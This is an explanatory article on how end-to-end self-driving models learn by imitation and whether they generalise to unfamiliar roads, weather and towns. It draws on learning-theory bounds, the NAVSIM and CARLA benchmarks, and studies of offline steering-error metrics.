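# Do End-to-End Driving Models Generalise to Unseen Roads and Conditions? The Evidence, and Why Having Seen the Test Environment Is a Weak Safety Assumption

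## How a learned steering model works, and what it means for it to have seen a road before

An end-to-end driving model is a single learned system that maps sensor input, usually camera images, to steering, other controls or a short planned path. Most such models learn by imitating recorded driving. Older self-driving designs divide the job among separate programs. One finds the lanes and the other vehicles, another predicts where those vehicles will go, and a planner chooses a path for a controller to follow. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute the appeal of the end-to-end design to weaknesses in how these programs pass information to one another. A detector can score well on its own task and still pass on information that the planner cannot use. In an end-to-end model, training adjusts every part to improve the driving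 output.

No engineer writes down what a road looks like, so the model has only its training data to go by, and people have to test it to find out how it drives on roads or in weather missing from those data. Researchers call the ability to cope with such cases generalisation. The generalisation gap is the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar conditions.

### From camera image to steering angle

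The model receives a camera image as a grid of numbers. Each layer of its neural network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines the results and passes them on. The last layer produces a steering command. Training adjusts these weights to produce good steering commands.

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes an early network of this kind, which steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel video image and a coarse laser range image, and passed them through 29 intermediate units to 45 output units. Each output unit represented one curvature of turn, and the van followed the curvature whose unit was most active. Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated images of roads rather than on a human's driving. It then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in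 sunny autumn weather.

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that when the artificial training roads curved less than the test road, the network made errors on sharp bends. His solution was to have a person drive the van for about five minutes while the network adjusted its weights to reproduce the driver's steering from the current camera image. Afterwards, the network could drive the same stretch and also parts of the road it had not seen. This is an early claim of generalisation to unseen road, but Pomerleau gave no figures comparing performance on the seen and unseen stretches, and he trained a separate network for each type of road.

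Copying recorded actions in this way is behavioural cloning. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, state it compactly. The training data are pairs of an observation oᵢ (the image) and the expert's action aᵢ (the steering). The model is a function F with weights θ, and training looks for the weights that

minimise Σᵢ ℓ( F(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ ),

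where ℓ measures the disagreement between the model's action and the expert's, for instance the squared difference of the two steering values. Nothing in this sum refers to roads. Any feature of the image that helps to reproduce the recorded steering lowers it, whether that feature is the curve of the kerb or a particular barn that happens to stand just before the bend. A model that relies on the kerb has learned something it can use elsewhere, and a model that relies on the barn has not, but on the recorded frames the two may agree with the driver equally well.

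At a junction, the image does not determine the action, because the driver may want to go left or right. Codevilla and colleagues therefore gave the network a command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", as an extra input. Recordings of good drivers also contain few examples of getting back to the middle of the lane, because good drivers stay there. To supply such examples, Pomerleau made 14 extra copies of each image by shifting it sideways in software, and gave each copy a corrected steering direction.

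NVIDIA's network used the same idea on a larger scale. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected data with three cameras behind the windscreen and treated the left and right views as views from a car that had drifted. They labelled these views, and further shifted and rotated ones, with a steering value that would bring the car back within two seconds. When driving, the network used only the centre camera. It had about 250,000 weights and was trained on some 72 hours of recordings to minimise squared steering error. The recordings covered day and night, and fog, rain and snow. Most of the non-highway driving came from central New Jersey.

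### What current models add

By 2020, NVIDIA's network generated lane boundaries and a desired trajectory instead of steering angles, and a separate controller did the steering (*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, 2020). Most of the field made the same change. Guan and colleagues point out that engineers can check a planned path against the road edge and nearby vehicles before the car follows it, which is hard to do with only a steering angle.

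Driving models also take in more data than they used to. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes the setup in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built from real recordings, where a model can receive images from eight cameras, laser data and the last 1.5 seconds of history. It must return eight points to pass through over the next four seconds. Many models also start from a pretrained backbone, a large network that has learned general features from images, or from images paired with text. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) leave three such backbones unchanged and train only a small driving network on top. Vision-language-action models such as *BLUE* (2026) combine a language model's abilities with path generation.

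Pretraining makes it unclear which conditions count as unseen. A developer may truthfully report that the driving data contain no snow, even though the backbone was pretrained on many pictures of snowy streets. In that case the model has processed images of snow but has not been trained to steer in it.

### Tests and scores

In an open-loop test, the model outputs a command for each image in a recording, and its commands don't affect which image comes next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated or real car, so its commands affect what it sees next. Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, explain why success in an open-loop test may not carry over to driving. Small errors in the same direction hardly raise the average error on recorded frames, but they take a moving car off its path and into positions the training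 data never covered, where errors can accumulate. Slow computation also has no effect on open-loop results, but it delays the commands to a moving car.

Steering error, the average difference between the model's steering and the human's, is the simplest open-loop measure. The equivalent for planned paths is displacement error, the distance between planned and recorded positions. Neither measure is very demanding when most of the recorded driving is easy. The *NAVSIM* paper (2024) cites a count that found about 75% of scenarios in the popular nuScenes dataset involve trivial straight driving. A network with no camera input reached state-of-the-art displacement errors on nuScenes using only data on the car's own motion.

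Closed-loop tests count what happens. For their simulated drives, Bojarski and colleagues recorded an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, charged six seconds for each, and defined

autonomy = 1 − (number of interventions × 6 s) / elapsed time.

If each intervention counts as six seconds of human driving, ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90% autonomy. On real roads, the car reportedly steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. At six seconds per intervention, 98% would mean one intervention every five minutes.

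On simulated routes, researchers more often report a success rate and a driving score. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 routes. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation. The driving score gives partial credit by combining the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

NAVSIM stands between open and closed loop. The model receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and the model gets no chance to correct itself. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

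PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC stands for the absence of at-fault collisions and DAC for staying within the drivable area. The terms in the bracket are progress along the route (EP), a safe time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). Every term lies between 0 and 1. For a path with full comfort, a safe time to collision and 80% of the possible progress, the bracket equals 11/12, or about 0.92. If the same path leaves the drivable area, DAC is 0, which makes the whole score 0. An at-fault collision with another road user also reduces the score to 0, while one with a static object halves it.

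Evaluators compute PDMS for each scene, then average over scenes and multiply by 100, as *ReactDrive* (2026) sets out. The average can hide differences that matter for safety, because a mean of 90 could come from a model that loses a tenth of the score in every scene or from one that plans perfectly in nine scenes and drives off the road in the tenth. NAVSIM's makers removed scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, that strategy scores 22 and human drivers score 95. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.0 and 94.6 for a camera-only model with additional training data. These scores describe single four-second plans, and *S2Planner* (2026) cautions against treating them as evidence about long drives among traffic that reacts.

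### Familiar data, permitted conditions and the safety case

Test conditions are in-distribution when they come from the same mix of places and conditions as the training data. A difference between the two mixes is a distribution shift. Mallak and Maalouf count these differences by describing each environment along five axes: rural or urban scene, season, weather, time of day, and the kind of other road users present. A test can then differ from the training conditions on one, two or three axes.

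The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a system is designed for, and people easily confuse it with the training distribution. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, mentions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. Developers choose these conditions, and their training data may not cover them all. A company can include rain at night in its ODD, for example, when its recordings contain hardly any. According to guidance from the University of York, developers who have set the limits should show that the vehicle is safe inside them, that it detects when the conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. A runtime monitor does the detecting by checking during driving for conditions the model may not handle.

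Developers bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which is built around a safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). In a safety case, a developer may well want to claim that the model has already seen the environment in which it will drive.

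### Five meanings of "seen before"

A model has prior exposure when its training data include the place or conditions in which it is later used. The term covers at least five different situations. Suppose a developer assures a regulator that its model has seen a particular country road. The model learned a bend on that road from drives on dry summer mornings, but now meets it on a wet winter night, with one lane closed, a row of cones and a temporary speed limit.

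The assurance might rest on the same recorded frames used in training. If someone replays the summer recordings to the model and finds a low steering error, that shows training worked but gives the regulator almost no evidence about the winter night. Few developers would openly offer this as evidence, but they can do so by accident if they split the data carelessly. Neighbouring video frames look almost alike (Bojarski and colleagues sampled only ten per second for this reason), so splitting the frames at random puts near-copies of the training images into the test set.

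Another drive past the same place is a more serious test. The frames are new, the traffic differs and the car sits a little differently in its lane, but the kerb and the barn haven't moved. Much testing on recorded data is of this type. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) reports that 89.6% of test scenes in NAVSIM's standard split lie within four metres of a training scene. Success at our bend on another summer morning shows only that the model can drive it on summer mornings. On the winter night the barn is in darkness, and following the remembered road layout would take the car into the closed lane.

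The training data may instead show the same place in other light or weather, such as the bend on a rainy afternoon and on a dry night. The model can then learn to connect one road shape with several appearances, which should help. Only a test can show whether rainy days and dry nights prepare it for a rainy night. If all the recordings date from dry summer mornings, the winter night differs from them on three of Mallak and Maalouf's axes (season, weather and time of day), and none of the axes covers the cones. A different speed limit can also change the task, even if the road stays the same. Tampuu and colleagues argue that the same view of a bend calls for different steering at different speeds, because a faster car must begin its turn earlier.

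A model may also have trained on many similar bends but never on this one. Its recordings might include hundreds of bends of similar radius, dozens of them wet and dark and a few with cones. It cannot use the barn as a landmark, so it must rely on features that bends have in common. It could well be better prepared for the winter night than a model trained on this very bend on forty summer mornings.

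In the loosest sense, a model has seen a road before if its training data came from the same broad region. That data includes the local lane markings, the signs and the side of the road people drive on, but perhaps no bend as sharp as the one being tested and no roadworks. NVIDIA's 98% figure comes from roads the model had seen in at least this sense, since most of the non-highway training data came from the part of New Jersey where the test drive took place. Bojarski and colleagues do not report whether the recordings included the test roads themselves.

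These meanings can't be ranked from weak to strong exposure, because familiarity with a place and familiarity with conditions can vary independently. Roadworks can also make a year of recordings of one bend misleading overnight, while experience of wet bends in general loses little value when one of them changes. If the ODD allows only fair weather and roads "not under construction", as in an example from the ISO vocabulary entry *operational design domain*, the winter night lies outside it, and safety depends on the car detecting that it may no longer drive on a road it has driven many times.

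So nobody can assess the developer's assurance to the regulator without knowing exactly what the training data contained and when it was recorded. The question is which of these kinds of exposure predicts safe driving, and for how long.

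## What learning theory promises, and under which assumptions

Learning theory offers a precise guarantee for one kind of familiarity. If new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and each case is an independent draw, a model with low error in training will probably have low error on the new cases too. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, start from a version of this guarantee for imitation. A developer has n recorded drives by an expert and a set Π of candidate policies, where a policy is a rule that turns what the car observes into an action. One of the candidates is the expert's own rule, and training picks the candidate that best matches the recordings. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of steps on which this candidate would disagree with the expert on new drives is at most a constant times

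log(|Π|/δ) / n.

More drives lower this limit, and a larger set of candidates raises it. Here n counts drives, not video frames, because the frames of one drive depend on each other. Longer recordings therefore do not generally improve the guarantee. A million frames from a hundred drives count as a hundred samples here, so a dataset's size in frames or hours is not enough to determine n.

This guarantee covers only new drives by the expert, which are what an open-loop test samples. It no longer applies once the model itself drives.

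### The model's actions choose the next image

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, explain that imitation learning violates the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The model's steering affects which image it receives next, so a drift can take the car to positions the human driver never took. A low error on the human's images does not show what the model will do there.

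Their bound on the resulting damage takes only a few steps to derive. Let a drive have T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). Let ε be the model's average chance per step of choosing a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert meets. Until the first disagreement, the car is exactly where the expert would have taken it, so ε still applies. The chance of at least one disagreement during the drive is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε. After a disagreement the car may be somewhere unfamiliar, and the worst case is a cost of 1 on every step, or T in total. A chance of at most Tε of losing at most T gives

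cost of the model ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

A one-minute drive at ten decisions per second has 600 steps. With an error rate of 0.001 per step, a car that recovers at once from every mistake has an expected 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 bad steps. If the car never recovers, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and summing this over all 600 steps gives an expected total of about 149 bad steps. The two cars have the same open-loop score. Over two minutes, the expected totals are 1.2 and about 502.

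The bound allows 360 bad steps in the one-minute drive. This is higher than 149 because the derivation treats every mistake, even one near the end, as if it ruined the whole drive. Still, mistakes do grow quadratically in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which each mistake reverses all later answers until another mistake reverses them back. With the same 600 steps and error rate, their formula gives about 126 mistakes.

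T²ε is a worst-case bound, so it is a poor forecast for a real car. It caps the penalty for each step at 1, whether the car touches a lane marking or hits a pedestrian, so the total cannot exceed the number of steps. At this error rate, the bound is higher than that total for any drive longer than 1,000 steps and therefore excludes nothing. The bound does show that no open-loop error rate is enough to certify a long drive without evidence of how well the car recovers from errors.

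Ross, Gordon and Bagnell express that fact as a number u, the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over for the rest of the drive. Letting the model drive throughout then adds at most uTε bad steps, which is three for the one-minute drive if u = 5. But ε is now the model's error rate in the situations it gets itself into, and recordings of human driving don't provide that rate.

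### DAgger: recording the model's own mistakes

To measure it, somebody has to let the model drive. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method Ross and colleagues proposed, does this repeatedly:

1. Record the expert driving and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let this policy drive, and record the action the expert would have taken in each situation it reaches.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

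In the early rounds, the expert may also take some of the actions so that a poor policy does not spend all its time in hopeless positions. After the final round, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart in a racing game, on a floating track with no barriers. A simple linear controller set the steering five times a second from a small colour image. When they trained it only on laps by a human expert, more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were very similar and contained little about recovering from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the controller never fell off. Training and testing took place on the same track, so the controller trained only on human laps had seen the test environment but not the positions into which its own errors took the kart.

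After enough rounds, DAgger is guaranteed to produce at least one policy with an extra cost of about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected. This removes the second factor of T, provided that u is small. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which is roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The kart's linear controller meets this condition, but a deep network does not. The theorem also does not cover roads or weather in which nobody collected data. DAgger is difficult to use in practice as well, because a flawed model has to drive to produce the examples. The sideways-shifted images that Pomerleau and NVIDIA used are an easier substitute, since they show the model what the camera would see if the car had drifted, without the car having to drift.

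### Do errors have to grow with the length of the drive?

Foster and colleagues argue that much of the quadratic growth comes from counting errors step by step. They consider instead the chance ρ that the model and the expert disagree anywhere in a whole drive. If the total cost of a drive can never exceed R, the extra cost is at most Rρ. With R = 600 and ρ = 1%, that is six bad steps. They then show that a common training objective, the log loss, controls this chance directly. The log loss penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the result is

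extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps does not appear. If the only cost is 1 for failing to arrive, R stays at 1 however long the route is. If every step can cost 1, then R = T and the growth is linear.

This does not contradict the 149 bad steps, because that calculation fixed the error rate at 0.001. At that rate, a policy has a 45% chance of disagreeing with the expert at least once in 600 steps. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, training on enough recorded drives would not produce such a policy. One condition is that the same network acts at every step, which is normal in driving. Another is that the candidate policies include the expert's own, which is much harder to believe. A human driver may react to a siren or to a remembered cyclist now hidden behind a bus, and a model that sees only current camera images cannot reproduce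 those reactions. If even the best candidate errs at some fixed rate per step, dependence on the length of the drive can return.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments, performance barely fell for a simulated walker and an Atari game as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. A toy car that chose between lanes on a grid did slightly worse on longer routes. The imitating network had the same architecture as the expert network, so the condition that the candidate policies include the expert was met by design.

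Human experts also make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how a learner can learn an expert's error-free behaviour from recordings that contain occasional random errors. When these errors occur about once per drive or more, the number of recordings needed can grow exponentially with the length of the drive. The growth is only polynomial if the learner can query the same error-prone expert about situations the learner itself reaches. The paper is mainly about language models, but the result supports DAgger's basic idea for any imitator.

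Another objection is that steering is continuous. If the driver turns the wheel by 2.00 degrees and the model by 2.01, their actions count as a mismatch, and this happens at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within about 1/n from n exact samples and still have a mismatch rate of 100%. The T²ε bound is then useless because ε = 1, and Foster and colleagues' result has the same problem because it depends on an equivalent measure of mismatch.

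Even steering differences of hundredths of a degree can grow. Suppose two cars behave identically in the middle of the lane but need opposite corrections after a drift. The expert never drifts, so the recordings from both cars look the same. Any smooth steering rule that fits these recordings will make a drift grow in at least one of the cars, even if both would return to the middle with nobody steering. In the mathematical version of this example, the driving error over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error on the recordings, up to a cap. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. If a system does not settle by itself, the factor can be 2ᵀ whatever the learning method, so ten steps could turn an error of 0.001 into one of about 1.

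Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a self-settling system. As training went on, the policy's error on held-out recordings fell, but it performed worse when run in the simulation. Random actions did better than every learned policy.

The figure of 1.05 comes from an example built to be difficult and should not be applied to a real car. If a car travels at 20 metres per second with its steering wheel held still, a heading error of one degree moves it sideways by about 0.35 metres every second, so the drift grows steadily rather than dying out or doubling at each step. The theorem shows that smooth dynamics and a careful expert are not enough for a guarantee, but it cannot establish how fast a particular car's errors grow.

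Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain behavioural cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's normal path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) report in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some recordings can supply this spread without repeatedly querying the expert. For systems that settle by themselves, they prove that a policy can also avoid the problem by predicting a long enough sequence of actions and carrying it out before observing again. They point out that a low-level controller that tracks target positions can make a system settle in this way. Driving models that output a path for a controller to follow may therefore avoid the problem more easily than models that output steering, although the proofs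 concern idealised systems.

Researchers still disagree about why action sequences help. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that robot policies that chose one action at a time from a slightly old observation often did as well as those that chose sequences. Rounding the steering to a fixed list of values makes exact matches possible, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives lower bounds in which the rounding error adds to the learning error and both still grow with the length of the task.

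Whichever side of the debate is right, prior exposure to a bend through forty clean passes gives a model forty samples of nearly the same path. A few recordings that start half a metre off that path could be more useful.

### When the mix of conditions changes

So far only the car's position has departed from the training data, while the road and weather stayed the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a change in the conditions themselves. They ask when a classifier trained on one distribution will work on another. For a classifier h that chooses between two answers, their bound is

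error in use ≤ error in training conditions + ½d + λ.

A developer can estimate the error in training conditions from held-out recordings. The term ½d measures how much the conditions in use differ from those in training, based on how often pairs of candidates disagree with each other. Each pair has one disagreement rate in training conditions and another in use, and ½d is the largest gap between the two rates over all pairs. Unlabelled images from the new city are enough to estimate it, because measuring disagreement does not require knowing which candidate is right.

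The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single candidate achieves on both sets of conditions. It is large when the correct answer to the same input differs between the two. For instance, if a model's input contains no information about speed, no candidate can steer correctly into the same bend at both 50 and 80 km/h. Estimating λ requires the correct actions in the new conditions, which a developer usually lacks before driving there.

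A change in proportions alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose fog makes up 0.1% of the training data, and the model errs on 20% of foggy frames and 0.1% of all others. Its overall error is

0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.1% ≈ 0.12%.

The developer then sends the car to a coast where fog makes up 5% of driving:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%.

The error has risen about ninefold, although the model is the same and its developer can truthfully say that the training data included fog. The original tests would barely have revealed the weakness, because a random sample of 10,000 frames from the training mix contains only about ten foggy ones, with about two errors among them. The chance that the sample contains no fog errors is roughly one in seven.

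The bound holds here but is loose. The share of fog has risen by 4.9 percentage points, so ½d is at most 4.9%. If some candidate handles both fog and clear air perfectly, λ is zero and the guaranteed limit is about 5%, compared with a true error of 1.1%. Between two real cities the bound can easily become useless, because a large network can tell their images apart almost perfectly, and ½d may then approach 100%. Even so, a high limit does not show that the model will fail in the second city. The bound also treats each frame separately, so it leaves out the effect of one steering error on the next image. Errors would also cluster, because fog comes in banks. A car in fog for a whole minute would make 120 errors in 600 steps, even if it recovered from each one immediately.

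### Copying the wrong cue

A model may also match the expert for the wrong reason, like the model in the previous section that steered by a barn instead of the kerb. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on when the driver brakes, so it is lit in most recorded frames of braking. A model that brakes whenever the light is on will reproduce the recordings very well. But when the model drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it has no cue to start braking for a pedestrian. Cropping the dashboard out of the image would make the model a better driver, even though it would have less information.

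The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that recordings can contain everything the expert saw without showing which parts of it caused the expert's actions. One common form of this problem affects models that receive several past frames. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes how such a model can infer the previous action and repeat it. This works well on recordings because drivers mostly keep doing what they are doing, but a car that has stopped at a light might stay there after the light turns green.

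More recordings of the same kind do not help, because they contain the same misleading cue. To address this, De Haan and colleagues train policies under many different guesses about which inputs matter, then find the right guess by letting policies act or by asking the expert. They tested this only in simplified settings. *GABRIL* (2025) addresses the same problem by using records of where people look to direct the model's attention.

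Causal confusion is a mechanism, not a theorem, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a particular network relies on a false cue. But it weakens one argument for relying on prior exposure, because a good result in a repeat test on the familiar road does not show whether the model follows the kerb or the barn.

### A guarantee for new environments

There is one line of theory that does bound performance in places the model has never seen. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, treat a whole environment as a single sample. A developer runs policies in N training environments and scores each run with a cost between 0 and 1. Since the policy drives during these runs, the cost already includes the effects of its own mistakes. The method selects a probability distribution over policies instead of a single one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

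expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √[ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ].

KL measures how far training has moved this distribution from one that the developer fixed before seeing the environments. It acts as a penalty for fitting the training environments closely. Suppose there are 1,000 environments, δ is 1%, and KL is 10, which is modest for a neural network. The square root is then about 0.10, so a system with no failures in training would have a certified average cost of at most 0.10. Majumdar and colleagues applied the approach to simulated obstacle avoidance and grasping, and to a small drone flying among obstacles.

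The guarantee requires the training and new environments to be independent draws from the same distribution. Randomly generated obstacle courses can meet this condition, but it is hard to see how cities could. If a company counts each city as one environment and has trained in ten, the square root in the formula is about 0.91, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Counting each street as an environment gives a much larger N, but streets in one city share their signs, markings and climate, so they are not independent samples of streets elsewhere. The bound also applies only to the average over environments, which can be low even if the model fails in a rare one. If the company chose its first ten cities for their wide roads and dry weather, the theorem does not apply to an eleventh with narrow streets and snow.

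## Simulator experiments: new towns, weather, light and unfamiliar obstacles

Theory gives no useful limit on how badly a model might drive in a new city, so researchers have to test models in unfamiliar places and count the failures. Most do this in simulators, where crashes do no harm and researchers can change the weather without changing the streets. On real roads, a new town usually also has different traffic and light, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure.

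### A new town costs more than new weather

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced *CARLA*, an open-source driving simulator that has since become the standard for closed-loop research. They trained their models in Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road, and kept the 1.4 km of Town 2 for testing. The training weather was clear days, clear sunsets, daytime rain and the wet streets just after it. Cloudy days and soft rain at sunset appeared only in the tests. A drive succeeded if the car reached its goal within the time the best route would take at 10 km/h. This was a low standard, because collisions did not end a drive and the car could ignore traffic lights.

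One of their systems was a behavioural-cloning network with about 14 hours of human driving as training data. They compared it with a modular pipeline of the older kind, which planned by hand-written rules. A further network used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. A year later, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CIRL*, started from an imitation network and improved it by reinforcement learning in the same training town. The hardest task was to cross town among cars and pedestrians, with these success rates:

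| System | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 83% | 82% | 38% | 42% |
| Modular pipeline | 77% | 89% | 24% | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| CIRL | 82% | 80% | 41% | 62% |

The behavioural-cloning network's score fell by one point in new weather and by 45 points in a new town. Routes in the new town, Town 2, were less than half as long on average (360 metres against 770), so the car had less opportunity to fail there. The difference is larger when collisions are measured by distance driven. The network hit a static object once every 5.4 km in the training town and once every 400 metres in the new town.

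Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town. When the same street appears in sun and in rain, the network has to rely on features that stay the same, or it will steer wrongly on some of its training images. Buildings and street layout don't vary in this way when all the recordings come from one town. The barn from the earlier example looks different in rain and at sunset, but it always stands before the same bend, so varied weather doesn't train the network to stop steering by it.

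The new weather may also have been easy. The modular pipeline did better in it than in the training weather, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed to the particular conditions they had chosen. CIRL did better when both the town and the weather were new than when only the town was, so the new weather must have been easier than the training weather in Town 2.

Liang and colleagues also tested harder weather. Their system had trained in daytime rain and at clear sunsets, but never in rain at sunset. On a navigation task in hard rain at sunset, it succeeded in 56% of drives in the training town and 5% in the new one. Under cloud at noon, the figures were 92% and 95%. The winter bend example raised a similar question, whether rainy days and dry nights prepare a model for a rainy night. Here, training on rain and sunset separately did not prepare the system for the two together, although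 the rain may also have been heavier than in training. The results for other weather were irregular. At a wet, cloudy sunset, the system did worse in the training town (64%) than in the new one (90%). Neither result could have been predicted from a list of the conditions in the training data.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stricter test called NoCrash. Any collision above a set force ends the drive and counts as a failure, and each route is driven at three levels of traffic. The paper's strongest model, CILRS, was a behavioural-cloning network with a larger image-processing part, pretrained on ordinary photographs. It learned from ten hours of driving by an expert program in one town.

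| Traffic | Training town and weather | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 24% |

An earlier network of the same family fell from 79% to 24% on the empty streets. CILRS cut this loss from 55 points to seven, so the loss from imitation learning in a new town depends heavily on the model. Much of the loss remained in traffic. Moving to a new town and weather reduced CILRS's successes by about a third in regular traffic and by over 40% in dense traffic. On the original CARLA task with traffic, its success rate fell only from 92% to 90% (for the best of five training runs). A benchmark that does not count collisions as failures can therefore hide a generalisation gap that a stricter one reveals.

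Training on more recordings of the same town did not reliably improve driving. Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and in most scenarios got the best results with ten. They attribute this to a lack of variety, since the extra hours mostly repeated what the first ten contained. With more data, the car also became more likely to stop and never start again. This is a case of causal confusion, in which the network learns to use the car's low speed as a cue to stay still. The car reacted better to other cars whose model and colour were common in the training data.

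Training itself was another source of uncertainty. The researchers trained the same network twelve times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. This alone changed success in traffic by up to 42%. Pretraining reduced the variation greatly on empty streets but only slightly in dense traffic. If a company retrains its model on identical recordings, road tests of the old version may therefore be a poor guide to how the new one drives.

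Driving policies that learn by trial and error also depend on where they were trained. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained three reinforcement-learning policies in Town 2 only, each with a different way of calculating rewards. Such policies learn from their own mistakes during training, so they should cope better than behavioural cloning when they drift into unfamiliar positions. On new routes in Town 2, they succeeded in 40%, 40% and 57% of drives. Over four other towns, their averages were 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8%, so the policy that did best in Town 2 did worst elsewhere. Those three averages are too low and too close together for a firm ranking, and two of the towns have motorways or roads on several levels, which makes them harder as well as new. The policy with the lowest average did have a safety advantage, because its collisions in the new towns happened at about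 5 km/h on average, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two.

### Steering error is a poor guide, and so is success in a familiar town

These experiments took many hours of simulated driving. Measuring a model's steering error on recordings would be far quicker. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested whether that error shows how well the model drives. They trained 45 networks in Town 1, varying the data, network size and training method, and evaluated each at several stages of training. They compared each version's squared steering error on recordings from Town 2, in weather that was also new, with its success rate when it drove there.

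The correlation between steering error and driving success was 0.39 in absolute value, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Steering error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in driving success (0.39 squared). The researchers had left out the half of the models with the worst steering error, and narrowing the range tends to weaken a correlation. But a developer choosing among serious candidates is also comparing models within that narrow range.

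Two of the networks had similar average steering errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Such failures may not show up in the average, because a large error that lasts a second or two at a junction barely affects an average taken over hours of recordings.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included views from two cameras angled to the sides. In theory, these views should help because they resemble what a car sees after it has drifted or turned too far. Changing the error formula also helped. One alternative measure counts the frames on which the steering is off by more than a tenth of the expert's steering value. The model that scored best on this measure also drove best in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with only 6 for squared error.

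That improvement did not fully carry over to harder driving. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a newer model on CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Two measures that had correlations of about 0.65 with success rate in the 2018 study had correlations of 0.56 and 0.22 with driving score in this one, so the comparison is not exact. Giving more weight to errors on frames where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. Aich and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much its output changed. All 82 variants shared one basic design, so the correlations may differ for other models.

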